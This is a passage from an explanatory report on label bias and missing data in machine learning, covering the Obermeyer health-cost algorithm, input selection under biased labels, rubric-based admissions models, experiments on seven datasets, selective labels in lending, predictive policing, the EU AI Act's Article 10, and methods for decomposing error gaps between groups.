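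A better fit to the spending data could have made selection worse. When the researchers trained their own cost model on this hospital's patients, its highest-risk group was 14.1% Black, compared with 17.7% for the commercial tool. They wrote that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health". Larger models and weaker regularisation can reduce underestimation, but here they would only have brought the predictions closer to spending.

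Cost was still a plausible choice of label. Insurers record it reliably, the care programmes exist partly to save money, and sicker patients cost more on average. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used tools of this type, it judged them by how well they predicted cost.

In response to the study, New York regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the tool, that it "significantly underestimates health needs for black patients" because it relied on historic spending (Star Tribune, 2019). This is underestimation in the everyday sense, since the tool predicted the recorded outcome, spending, about correctly. According to FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*, the regulators identified the tool as Impact Pro and told the company to show that it was not discriminatory or stop using it.

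### What changing the label achieved

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models that differed only in their label and did not use race as an input. One predicted total cost, another avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the last predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. For each model, the table shows what share of all costs and illness in the test data belonged to the 3% of patients it ranked highest.

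| Label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the selected patients, to 26.7%. It reduced the selected group's share of total costs but hardly affected its share of avoidable costs, those a care programme has the best chance of preventing. A health system that wanted to save money would therefore have lost little by selecting patients according to illness. The 26.7% is a more realistic estimate of what a new label could achieve than 46.5%, because it comes from a working model that used only information from the previous year.

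Doctors corrected only a small part of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with the same scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health at each score.

The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own data for 3,695,943 patients. By one measure, Black patients in these data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. In a test, the two teams kept the inputs and the training process but replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The manufacturer had not yet put the new label into use when the study appeared.

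Choosing a replacement label is harder than retraining the model, as Obermeyer said in a news story reproduced by the AI Incident Database. A count of chronic conditions, for example, depends largely on what doctors have diagnosed. Black patients in the study were sicker than White patients but had fewer outpatient visits (4.3 a year compared with 4.9), so doctors may have missed more of their illnesses.

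*The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026) trained models to choose which 10% of people without a recorded diagnosis should have a test. When measured blood values replaced recorded diagnoses as the label for diabetes, the models found 89% of the non-white participants who had undiagnosed diabetes, up from 32%. The result for white participants did not change. The models found more cases mainly because they selected 74% of non-white participants for testing instead of 26%. Only about 3% of those selected had the disease in both cases, so the models had not become much better at telling which non-white participants had it. Undiagnosed diabetes was nearly four times as common among non-white participants as among white participants, and the models trained on recorded diagnoses had selected too few non-white participants for testing.

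### When an extra input makes predictions worse

Developers don't always have a better label. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) examines which inputs a model should use when its label is biased. The usual advice to include every available input is sound for predicting the label itself, because an informative input should improve the predictions and the model can ignore a useless one. But when the label is biased, an input that improves predictions of the label can make predictions of the true outcome worse.

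Arrest records show how this happens. Suppose that police in one neighbourhood make an arrest for 30% of offences, and police in another for 10%. Two people, one from each neighbourhood, were each arrested three times last year. The person from the heavily policed neighbourhood probably committed about 10 offences and the other about 30. If each person's offending tends to move halfway back towards an average of 20 offences a year, the first will commit about 15 this year and the second about 25, but the first will have 4.5 arrests on average and the second 2.5. A model that predicts arrests from past arrests and neighbourhood will correctly give the first person the higher number. A judge who treats that number as a measure of future crime will consider the wrong person more dangerous. If the model didn't use neighbourhood, it would give both people the same score.

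Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved a general result. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the recorded label, X the inputs that the model already has and Z the extra input. Suppose that the model predicts Y′ as well as its inputs allow, and measure its error as the average squared difference between its predictions and Y. Then

change in error from adding Z = (improvement in predicting Y′) − 2 × (covariance of the new predictions with Y, among people with the same X)

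The covariance is an average over all values of X. The improvement in predicting Y′ is never negative, so adding Z reduces the error only if the new predictions also follow the true outcome closely enough. If the covariance is zero or negative, a Z that changes the predictions always makes them worse.

The condition is simpler when the predictions depend linearly on Z. The researchers show that a developer should leave Z out if, among people with the same X, it is positively related to the label and negatively related to the true outcome, or the reverse. Their formula also implies a stricter test, that adding Z reduces the error only if d/c is greater than ½, where c is the amount the label rises with each unit of Z and d is the amount the true outcome rises. An input can therefore increase the error even when it is related to the label and the true outcome in the same direction, if the biased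 label makes it look more than twice as important as it is.

The same test shows that the usual advice holds when the label differs from the truth only by random noise unrelated to the inputs. In that case, c equals d and every informative input helps. Randomly wrong labels are therefore less of a problem for choosing inputs than systematically wrong ones.

The researchers also simulated arrests with a model in which a one-standard-deviation increase in policing directly raises arrests by 0.4 standard deviations. They report that leaving out the neighbourhood gives better predictions of offending when neighbourhood has only a weak effect on behaviour. The equations in the preprint by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues (2023) imply that this holds until the neighbourhood's effect on offending reaches about 0.38, almost as strong as the effect of policing on arrests.

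In practice, a developer can calculate c from the records but needs the true outcome to calculate d. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues demonstrated this with 25,918 felony cases from a large US county. The records contained later arrests but not later crimes, so the researchers simulated the crimes under different assumptions. Leaving out the place of arrest improved the predictions if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age with the same number of arrests. Including it was better if they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. The researchers could not tell from the data alone which assumption was true. They suggest collecting true outcomes for at least a small sample, which may be enough to choose the inputs even if it is too small to train a model.

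### Fewer inputs, more high-need patients

The health data from the Obermeyer study contain both the biased label and a better one, so Zanger-Tishler and colleagues could test their argument directly. They trained two models to predict future cost, one with 150 inputs, including past costs and demographic information, and one with 128 inputs, all describing the patient's current health. They then counted how many of the patients that each model selected had at least three chronic diseases the following year.

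The smaller model found more of these high-need patients at every programme size tested and also selected more Black patients. Among people in the same health, those with high past spending tend to have high future spending, but this may reflect access to care more than illness. Removing past costs stopped the model from favouring patients for that reason.

The test has limits. It used synthetic records that imitate real patient records, because Obermeyer and colleagues could not release the real ones. The larger model also used race as an input, unlike the commercial tool, and the researchers removed race and past costs together. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from removing race, which could not improve the commercial tool.

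The smaller model still learned from spending, so it would give more weight to a disease that is expensive to treat than to an equally serious one that is cheaper to treat. Leaving out inputs reduces the effect of a biased label but does not correct the label. Training on a direct measure of illness, where one is available, addresses the cause of the bias.

### How an admissions model inherits bias

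The theorem shows when to remove an input, but it doesn't help a developer find the harmful inputs among thousands. This is especially hard with text. A common method converts each document into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its content, and no single number has a clear meaning. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) studies how these numbers carry bias from the labels into a model's predictions.

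The researchers used 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy from the 2025–2026 admissions round. Each application included a résumé, transcripts, essays and letters of recommendation, and admissions officers had given it a score from 4 to 20. The researchers treated these scores as the truth, then made biased copies by raising men's scores and lowering women's by an average of b points each. They varied b from 0 to 2.5, so the largest average advantage for men was 5 points.

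To measure a model's bias, they adapted a method from studies of hiring discrimination, in which researchers send employers identical applications under different names. They made a male and a female version of each application by changing names, pronouns and other signs of gender. The bias is the average difference between the model's predictions for the two versions. The researchers proved that, if the errors in the labels depend only on gender, this difference has two parts:

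total bias = (bias of a model trained on true labels) + (men's average label error − women's average label error) × (change in the apparent probability of being male)

The last factor measures how much an application's representation reveals about gender. Each version's representation alone gives a probability that the applicant is a man, and the factor is the difference between the two probabilities. If the representation reveals nothing, the factor is 0 and the model can't pass on the bias in the labels, however large it is. With ordinary embeddings, the factor was 0.91, so the model passed on nearly all of that bias. A separate model could use the embeddings to tell men from women almost perfectly, although the researchers had removed gender from the inputs.

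The other part of the bias was −0.64 points (±0.56), which means a model trained on the original scores favoured women. Isley and colleagues think the cause was missing information. If women are more likely to have experience that the officers value, such as public service, and the embeddings capture that experience poorly, the model can use gender as a substitute. Their evidence is that the gap between men's and women's scores was only 0.17 points and not statistically significant once they accounted for more detailed information about the applicants.

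The two parts can cancel out. By these figures, total bias is −0.64 + 0.91 × 2b, which is about 0 when b is 0.35. An auditor who compared the male and female versions would then find no bias, although the labels gave men an advantage of 0.7 points. At the largest advantage, the formula gives a bias of 3.9 points in favour of men. When the researchers used a model trained on labels with this advantage to select the top 20% of applicants, they selected almost no women, and the selected applicants had lower original scores.

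Missing information also makes it harder to identify negative legacy from a model's behaviour. Isley and colleagues point out that Amazon's recruiting tool could have marked down the word "women's" even after training on fair hiring records, if its inputs left out relevant qualifications correlated with gender.

### Scoring applications against a rubric

Isley and colleagues proposed giving the model only information that experts consider relevant. With the admissions staff, they drew up a rubric of 396 measures. Of these, 335 came from transcripts, such as grades in particular subjects, and the rest came from letters, essays and résumés. A language model scored every application on each measure. The researchers then trained a simple regression model on these scores, using the same biased labels as before.

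The rubric model had almost no bias between the male and female versions, even with the largest advantage for men. It also selected the most gender-balanced and highest-scoring groups of all the methods in the main test. Adding the ordinary embeddings to the rubric made the model more accurate at predicting the biased labels but less accurate at predicting the original scores. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues described this effect. Once a model has the relevant information, the remaining information in the embeddings mostly helps it reproduce the bias.

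The researchers compared the rubric with three ways of removing gender from ordinary embeddings:

- **Neutral wording.** They replaced names, pronouns and other signs of gender before creating the embeddings. A model could still tell men from women well above chance, so biased labels could still influence it.
- **Removing correlations with gender.** They adjusted every number in the embeddings to be uncorrelated with gender. This pushes the selected group towards the same mix of men and women as the applicants, even if one group is better qualified, and it selected a lower-scoring group than the rubric did.
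- **Averaging two predictions.** They averaged each applicant's predictions as a man and as a woman. This removes all bias between the two versions by design, but it also removed the part that had made up for missing information about women. The model selected fewer women and a less well-prepared group than the rubric model.

The main test favoured the rubric because it treated the officers' own scores as the truth, and the researchers had built the rubric from the officers' scoring guide and revised it when early results differed sharply from the officers' judgments. They therefore ran another test that used first-year grades in quantitative courses as the true outcome. The rubric again selected students with better results than ordinary embeddings did, and the share of women it selected changed much less as the bias grew. But this test covered only students who had enrolled, so it can't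 show how well the method would have judged the applicants the programme rejected.

A rubric gives less protection when the bias favours a relevant qualification instead of a gender. In another test, the researchers raised the scores of applicants who had studied business, economics or engineering, most of whom were men, and lowered everyone else's. The rubric model still treated the male and female versions of an application alike, and it selected more women than the model with ordinary embeddings. But the rubric included the applicants' subjects, so the model learned to give these three subjects too much weight. As the advantage given to them grew, the original scores of the applicants it selected fell and eventually dropped below those of the applicants selected with ordinary embeddings.

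## Missing people compared with wrong labels in seven datasets

Negative legacy can consist of wrong labels, missing people or both, and a developer with limited time needs to know which to fix first. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) tested the two separately by introducing wrong labels into seven datasets and removing people from them. Wrong labels did far more harm, and the researchers concluded that their field gives too much weight to under-representation. However, they removed people at random, whereas in lending and policing people are often missing from the data for reasons connected with the outcome.

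### One fault at a time

Five of the datasets are tables: Adult, the ProPublica records, the newer census data (used to predict who has a job), German credit records, and Communities and Crime, which covers violent crime in US communities. The other two contain medical images. One has chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and the other, Fitzpatrick17k, has photographs of skin conditions. The researchers used Adult twice, once with sex as the sensitive attribute and once with marital status. They never gave the models the sensitive attribute as an input.

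The researchers created under-representation by deleting 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data. They created label bias by flipping 20%, 80% or all of the group's positive labels to negative, so that some high-earning women became low earners in the records. They also changed the strength of proxies in two ways. One was to add an input equal to the sensitive attribute plus random noise, which was a stronger proxy when there was less noise. The other was to weaken the existing proxies by removing the input most closely correlated with the attribute, then the next, and so on.

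The researchers split each dataset into training and test records, then damaged only the training records, so the flipped labels could not hide a model's errors. The test records could still contain faults from the original data, such as the ProPublica labels' reliance on arrests.

The table shows the average equal opportunity gap over ten runs. The models were logistic regression for the tabular datasets and neural networks for the image datasets. To measure proxy strength, the researchers trained a classifier to predict the sensitive attribute from the other inputs. A strength of 0.5 means the classifier did no better than guessing, and 1 means it ranked every member of one group above every member of the other.

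| Dataset (disadvantaged group) | Original data | 80% of group deleted | Whole group deleted | 20% of positives flipped | All positives flipped | Proxy strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (women) | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Adult (unmarried people) | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| ProPublica (Black defendants) | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
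| Communities and Crime (non-white) | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Census employment (non-white) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| German credit (aged 25 or under) | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| NIH chest X-rays (women) | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Fitzpatrick17k (dark skin) | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.89 |

In Adult, deleting 80% of the women raised the gap only from 0.08 to 0.09. Flipping 20% of the high-earning women's labels raised it to 0.21, and flipping all of them raised it to 0.55. In the chest X-rays, a positive label means the patient has a disease, so a larger gap means more missed diagnoses among women. The gap rose from 0.01 to 0.06 when the training data contained no women, and to 0.48 when the researchers flipped all the women's positive labels.

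Deleting every woman from Adult did about as much damage as flipping 20% of the labels. The gap reached 0.21 with logistic regression, 0.25 with a support vector classifier and 0.30 with a random forest. Adult records whether a person is a husband or a wife, so a model trained only on men can learn that husbands tend to earn more but can learn nothing about wives. This probably explains part of the increase in the gap.

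By contrast, deleting every unmarried person from the training data narrowed the gap between married and unmarried people. About 45% of the married people had high incomes, compared with 7% of the unmarried. A model trained only on married people could not learn that signs of being single go with a low income, and it found 37% of the unmarried high earners instead of 29%.

### Why flipped labels did more harm than deletions

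Much of the difference comes from the threshold. Let p be the chance that a woman with certain inputs has a high income, and let f be the share of high-earning women with flipped labels. If the inputs reveal that she is a woman, the model learns a chance of (1 − f) × p. It predicts a high income only if this is above ½, which means that

p > 1 / (2 × (1 − f))

With 20% of the labels flipped, a woman needs a true chance of high income above 0.625, instead of 0.5, to pass. With half or more flipped, no woman can pass, because even a woman certain to have a high income would have a recorded chance of at most 0.5. The results on Adult are close to this. Logistic regression identified 53% of the high-earning women with the original labels, 40% with 20% of the labels flipped, 7% with 80% flipped and 5% with all flipped.

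Deleting women at random leaves p roughly unchanged. If 11% of the women had high incomes before, about 11% of the remaining women do too, and the model learns the same pattern from fewer examples. Adult's training data contained about 12,500 women, so deleting 80% of them left roughly 2,500, including some 280 high earners. That is apparently enough for logistic regression, which has few weights to fit.

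Deletion did do some harm to image networks, which have far more weights. After the researchers deleted 80% of the pictures of dark skin from Fitzpatrick17k, the network's balanced accuracy was 4 points lower for dark skin than for light skin. With the original data, it had been 1 point higher.

### How proxies direct the harm

A model can apply a group's biased labels to that group only if it can recognise the group's members. Proxies for membership were strongest in both Adult tests, in Communities and Crime and in the chest X-rays, and flipping all the positive labels produced the largest gaps in these four. Isley and colleagues' formula for admissions scores implies the same thing.

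The datasets also differ in other ways, such as the size of the disadvantaged group, so comparing them is only suggestive. The researchers' experiment of removing proxies one at a time is better evidence. As the proxies in Adult weakened, flipping labels widened the gap less. The effect was smaller in the census employment data, which had weak proxies to begin with.

When the features are weak proxies for race, wrong labels for one group harm both groups. In the ProPublica records, where the positive outcome is not reoffending, the equal opportunity gap was 0.17 with the original labels and 0.15 after the researchers flipped every positive label among Black defendants. The model couldn't easily distinguish Black defendants from white ones, so it predicted reoffending more often for both. The share of non-reoffenders it identified correctly fell from 68% to 7% among Black defendants and from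 85% to 22% among white defendants. The support vector classifier identified none in either group, so its gap was 0, and an auditor who looked only at the gap would have considered it perfectly fair.

### Is it better to leave a group out?

Ceccon and colleagues suggest that when a group's labels are even mildly biased, it may be better to omit the group from the training data. They compared models trained without the disadvantaged group to models trained on all its records, with 20% of its positive labels flipped to negative. Omitting the group gave the smaller average gap in six of the eight tests.

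The results varied widely from run to run. The advantage of omission was larger than its standard deviation only for marital status in Adult (0.13 ± 0.06). It was 0.01 ± 0.08 for women in Adult and 0.09 ± 0.17 for German credit, so a developer who trained a single model could easily get the opposite result. Even the marital status result is doubtful support for the claim, because omission narrowed that gap with correct labels too. For women in Adult, the other two methods produced smaller gaps when the women were kept. The random forest had a gap of 0.20 with the mildly biased labels and 0.30 with no women.

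Small test sets cause some of this variation. The German dataset has 1,000 records, and a test set of a tenth of them would include only about 11 people aged 25 or under with good credit, so one changed prediction would move their true positive rate by 9 percentage points. Ferrara calls cases like this a "no-power zone", where a group is too small for a test to show that a model is unfair. The gap in the German data barely changed as young applicants were deleted, but this is little evidence that deletion is harmless, because the test set has so few young applicants.

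Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their results as an excuse to neglect inclusion. They recommend keeping scarce, high-quality records of disadvantaged groups for testing models, because adding these records to the training data often helps little.

### When successful people are missing

The finding that missing people matter less than wrong labels depends on deleting people at random, which leaves the group's success rate intact. If Adult instead lacked 20% of its high-earning women but still had all the low-earning ones, the recorded share of high earners among women would fall from 11.4% to 9.3%. Flipping the same women's labels would lower it to 9.1%. When success is rare, losing successful people from the data distorts the recorded rate about as much as mislabelling them.

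Lenders try to lend to people who will repay, so selective labels, the missing repayment outcomes of refused applicants, leave gaps of this kind. The gaps can cover most of the data. *Hidden Tails* (2026) analyses the 2012 records of the American lender LendingClub, in which repayment is unknown for 337,277 of 390,644 applications.

Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, approved 1,967 applicants at random, including people it would normally have refused. According to *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024), 66% of them fell behind on payments for at least three months in a row, compared with 39% of the 39,579 applicants accepted in the usual way. A model trained only on the accepted applicants would therefore learn from people much more likely to repay than the average applicant.

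These figures also allow a rough estimate for the people Monedo refused. According to the paper, Monedo had accepted between 20% and 40% of applicants. If the random sample represents all applicants, between 73% and 84% of those Monedo refused would have fallen behind, so recording every refused applicant as a bad borrower would be wrong for the other 16% to 27%.

The paper proposes a more cautious way to label refused applicants. A filter first removes those who are very different from the accepted applicants. A simple model then labels only the remaining applicants it is most confident about, and a stronger model trains on the enlarged data. The method doesn't aim to remove all the bias, because there is little basis for guessing whether people unlike any past borrower would have repaid.

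### Fairness among the accepted

Selective labels also make fairness hard to measure. As *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out, a lender can compare groups' approval rates without knowing who would have repaid, but it needs that information for measures that depend on the true outcome, such as the equal opportunity gap.

A lending model can seem fairer than it is when it is tested only on people who received loans. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, studied 7,414 applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, 45% of which led to a loan. People from disadvantaged regions made up 21.7% of the applicants but 19.7% of the borrowers. The researchers simulated a repayment outcome for every applicant so they could test models on everyone. Whichever method they used, the gap in predicted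 risk between disadvantaged regions and the rest was smaller in tests on borrowers alone than in tests on all applicants.

That simulation assumed that the recorded information accounted for any link between the bank's choices and repayment. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, proved that when loan officers also rely on information missing from the data, discrimination in their past decisions can make a model more favourable to the group that suffered it.

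Suppose four minority applicants have identical files, but a loan officer learns from interviews that their chances of repaying are 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. An unbiased officer lends to anyone with a chance of at least 0.5, while a biased one requires at least 0.8 from minority applicants. The table shows the chance of a good outcome that a model would learn for people with this file, whose true average chance of repaying is 0.6.

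| What the model learns from | Unbiased officer | Biased officer |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment by accepted applicants only | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Repayment, with refused applicants recorded as defaulters | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| The officer's decisions | 0.75 | 0.25 |

With the first kind of data, the officer's bias makes the model more generous to minority applicants, because only the best one got a loan. With the other two kinds, the model inherits the officer's bias. So a developer who knows that a bank discriminated can't tell which way a model will err without also knowing whether and how refused applicants appear in the bank's data.

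### Crimes that nobody recorded

Rambachan and Roth assume that whenever the outcome is recorded, it is recorded accurately. Arrest data don't meet this assumption, because they also reflect where the police patrol and whom they stop. An offence that leads to no arrest is missing from a map of recorded crime, which is sampling bias. In reoffending data, the offender is still included but has the wrong label.

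*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) cites figures in which Black people are an estimated 12.5% of illegal drug users in the United States but account for 29% of drug arrests. That is about 2.9 times as many arrests per user as among everyone else. The comparison is rough because drug arrests also include arrests for dealing, and police may arrest the same person more than once. *Racial Disparities in the Enforcement of Marijuana Violations in the US* (2022) calls drug arrests "a weak and biased proxy for offending". It notes that even the developer of PredPol, a program that predicts where crime will happen, advised against using the program for drug offences.

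Predictions can also affect the next set of records. If a program sends officers to the districts with the most recorded crime, they will find more crime there, and the program will send more officers. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) modelled this process in Baltimore and found that it concentrated the police in certain areas. Black neighbourhoods received more police on average in most of the simulations, but this varied with the type of crime and the algorithm. In an earlier simulation of Oakland, Lum and Isaac found a bias specifically against Black neighbourhoods.

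### The Data Bias Profile

In a real dataset, a developer doesn't know which labels are wrong. Ceccon and colleagues therefore looked for signs of bias that a developer could calculate without an unbiased test set. They combined three measures into a prototype called the Data Bias Profile:

- The representation difference is the advantaged group's share of the records minus the disadvantaged group's share. For women in Adult, it is 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36.
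- The separation difference is meant to detect label bias. It measures how much better a model separates positive from negative cases when the positive cases come from the advantaged group. It averages two comparisons, one within each group and one across the groups.
- Proxy strength is the measure in the table of results above.

When the researchers added faults to the data, each measure responded mainly to the fault it was designed to detect, though the separation difference hardly changed on the ProPublica records. The profile was also of some use in choosing remedies. For marital status in Adult, it showed strong proxies and considerable label bias, and removing the input most closely correlated with marital status greatly reduced the model's unfairness. The same step had almost no effect on the census employment data, where the profile showed weak proxies.

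The separation difference can miss label bias completely. Suppose assessors consistently hold women to a higher standard. If the inputs reveal both sex and qualifications, a model can predict the assessors' decisions perfectly and will rank every positive case above every negative one. The separation difference is then 0, no matter how unfair the standard is. The researchers' experiments suited this measure because they flipped labels at random, which made the labels harder to predict. The separation difference can also wrongly indicate bias if an outcome is naturally harder to predict in one group. Ceccon and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to tell biased data from data that accurately record a difference between groups.

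The representation difference means little unless the developer knows the group's real share of the population. It may also change very little when people are missing from only part of the group. If 20% of the high-earning women were missing from Adult, the difference would rise only from 0.36 to 0.37.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act sets rules for the data behind high-risk AI systems, which include many systems used in hiring, credit scoring, policing and medicine. The amended text, given in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires developers to state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure, so a developer who used medical spending as a measure of illness would have to disclose that. Developers must also look for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, "especially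 where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", as in the feedback loop in policing. They must then take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and mitigate the biases they identify.

Article 10 also requires the data to be "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. It doesn't specify how to measure these qualities or how much bias is acceptable. Ceccon and colleagues hope their profile can become a tool for showing compliance, but it has no thresholds either. Their experiments suggest that developers should not treat representation as the main test, because a dataset with the right number of women can still produce a badly biased model if the women's labels are wrong.

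Checking for bias often requires information about race, health or other characteristics that EU privacy law specially protects. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved the permission to use such data from Article 10 to a new Article 4a. The permission previously covered only developers of high-risk systems. It now also covers organisations that use those systems, as well as developers and users of other AI. They may process the data only when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data and delete them once they have corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

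The same regulation postponed Article 10 itself, which was due to apply from 2 August 2026. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The European Union attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. Systems already on the market by the relevant date must comply only if their design later changes significantly. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

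## Finding the source of a gap in medical predictions

Ceccon and colleagues damaged their seven datasets themselves, so they knew what had caused each gap. An investigator who finds that a hospital's model makes more errors for one group of patients has to infer the cause from the gap. Some methods divide the errors into parts to show whether the model needs more records, better inputs or a different design. These methods can't show whether the labels are wrong, because they count errors by comparing the model's predictions with those labels.

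### Noise, model bias and variance

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's average error into three parts. Noise is the irreducible error, which even the best possible model makes. To define the other two, imagine training the same kind of model on many datasets of the same size. Model bias is the error that arises because the typical prediction of these models differs from the best possible one. Variance is the error that arises because individual models differ from the typical one. The gap between two groups is then

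gap = |difference in noise + difference in model bias + difference in variance|

The following invented figures show how an investigator would use this.

| | Group A | Group B | Difference | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.01 | More inputs |
| Model bias | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | A more flexible model |
| Variance | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.05 | More records |
| Total error | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.08 | |

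More records of group B would help most here. Variance tends to differ when one group has few records or unusually varied features and the model is flexible enough to overfit them. Model bias differs when the model is too restricted to fit both groups, such as a straight line fitted to a relationship that is curved in only one of them. Noise differs when the inputs are less informative about one group's outcomes than the other's. Chen and colleagues proved that, in this case, a developer without new inputs can equalise the errors only by making some predictions worse than necessary. They consider this hard to justify in medicine.

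Underestimation can come from variance, model bias or noise. Too few records cause variance, and too much regularisation causes model bias. The threshold effect counts as noise because it affects even the best possible yes-or-no rule.

The parts are not equally easy to measure. An investigator can estimate variance by retraining the model on random samples of the data, but separating noise from model bias is difficult when there are many inputs. Chen and colleagues therefore also plot each group's error as the number of training records n grows, and fit the curve

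error ≈ α × n^(−β) + δ

where δ is the error that would remain with unlimited records. If the groups' curves are heading for the same δ, more records should close the gap. If they are heading for different values, the developer needs new inputs or another type of model. Noise is the same for every model, so comparing two types of model on the same data can show whether the choice of model matters.

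### Deaths in intensive care

Chen and colleagues tried this on the notes of 25,879 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. Their model, a regularised logistic regression, used the words staff wrote in the first 48 hours to predict whether a patient would die in hospital. Among the five ethnic groups, its error rate was lowest for Hispanic patients and highest for patients recorded as "Other".

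A shortage of records doesn't explain this pattern. Hispanic patients had the lowest error rate but made up about 3% of the data, while White patients made up 71%. Differences in death rates explain some of it. A rule that predicted survival for everyone would be wrong for 18.4% of the "Other" group and 10.3% of Hispanic patients. But Black patients had a death rate of 10.9%, nearly the same as Hispanic patients, and a very different error rate.

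The researchers then looked for the kinds of patient that accounted for the differences. They used a program to sort the words in the notes into 50 topics and compared error rates within each topic.

| Topic of the notes | Hispanic | White | Asian | Black | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 12.3% | 18.5% | 21.6% | 25.4% | 30.2% |
| Arteries and heart disease | 3.8% | 10.0% | 5.4% | 5.3% | 20.4% |

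For cancer patients, adding training records did not reduce the error in every group, so Chen and colleagues recommended collecting more information about each patient instead, such as laboratory results and fuller medical histories. The dataset has only 832 Hispanic and 583 Asian patients, and few of them would have had cancer, so the figures for those groups are uncertain.

The same method led to different advice on other datasets. In a test on book reviews, only 18% of the reviews were of books by women, and the model predicted ratings less accurately for those books. The curves for male and female authors were approaching almost the same δ, so the researchers concluded that more reviews of women's books might remove the gap. On the Adult census records, the model missed 41% of the high earners among women in managerial jobs, compared with 16% among men. The difference was much smaller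 in other occupations. Chen and colleagues suggest dividing "managerial" into finer categories, which amounts to adding an input.

### Aleatoric and epistemic discrimination

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) divides the causes of a gap between groups into two kinds. Aleatoric discrimination is inherent in the distribution of the data, and epistemic discrimination comes from the developer's choices. To separate them, the researchers work out the highest accuracy any classifier could reach if the groups' error rates could differ by no more than a chosen amount. Repeating this for every possible amount produces a curve they call the fairness frontier. The position of the frontier measures aleatoric discrimination, and a model's distance from it measures epistemic discrimination.

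Nobody can check every possible classifier, so Wang and colleagues devised an algorithm that calculates an upper bound on the frontier. They compared this bound with the results of five existing methods for equalising error rates. On Adult and the ProPublica records, the best methods came close to the bound, so a better algorithm could improve on them only slightly.

The researchers then randomly deleted inputs from the Adult dataset. They erased each of a man's inputs with a probability of 10% and each of a woman's with a probability of 10%, 50% or 70%, and filled the blanks with the most common value. As more of the women's data went missing, the frontier fell, so a model could still treat men and women similarly, but only with lower overall accuracy. Better algorithms cannot recover the lost information, so the remedy is to collect it. The researchers trained and tested on the same records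 to keep sampling error out of the comparison, so the results describe what is possible on those records rather than how the methods would perform on new people.

Aleatoric discrimination roughly corresponds to Chen and colleagues' noise, and epistemic discrimination to model bias and variance combined. The frontier also shows how much accuracy is lost at each degree of equality, while the three-part version shows more specifically what to fix.

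### Why neither method detects label bias

Both methods depend on the recorded labels being correct. Chen and colleagues state that historical bias in labels is outside the scope of their work, and Wang and colleagues mention noisy labels only as a subject for future research. The assumption is reasonable for deaths in hospital, which staff are unlikely to misrecord, but much weaker for diagnoses.

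Suppose doctors diagnose a heart condition in men with two symptoms but in women only with three. A model that knows each patient's sex and symptoms can reproduce these diagnoses perfectly. Its noise, model bias and variance are all zero, and the fairness frontier allows complete accuracy with no gap. Yet the model misses every woman with two symptoms. The health-care tool that predicted cost would also look good by these methods, because it predicted spending about equally well for Black and White patients.

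Suppose instead that doctors miss 20% of women's cases at random. This error does show up, but as noise. An investigator who followed the advice to collect more inputs would waste the effort, because no input can predict random misses.

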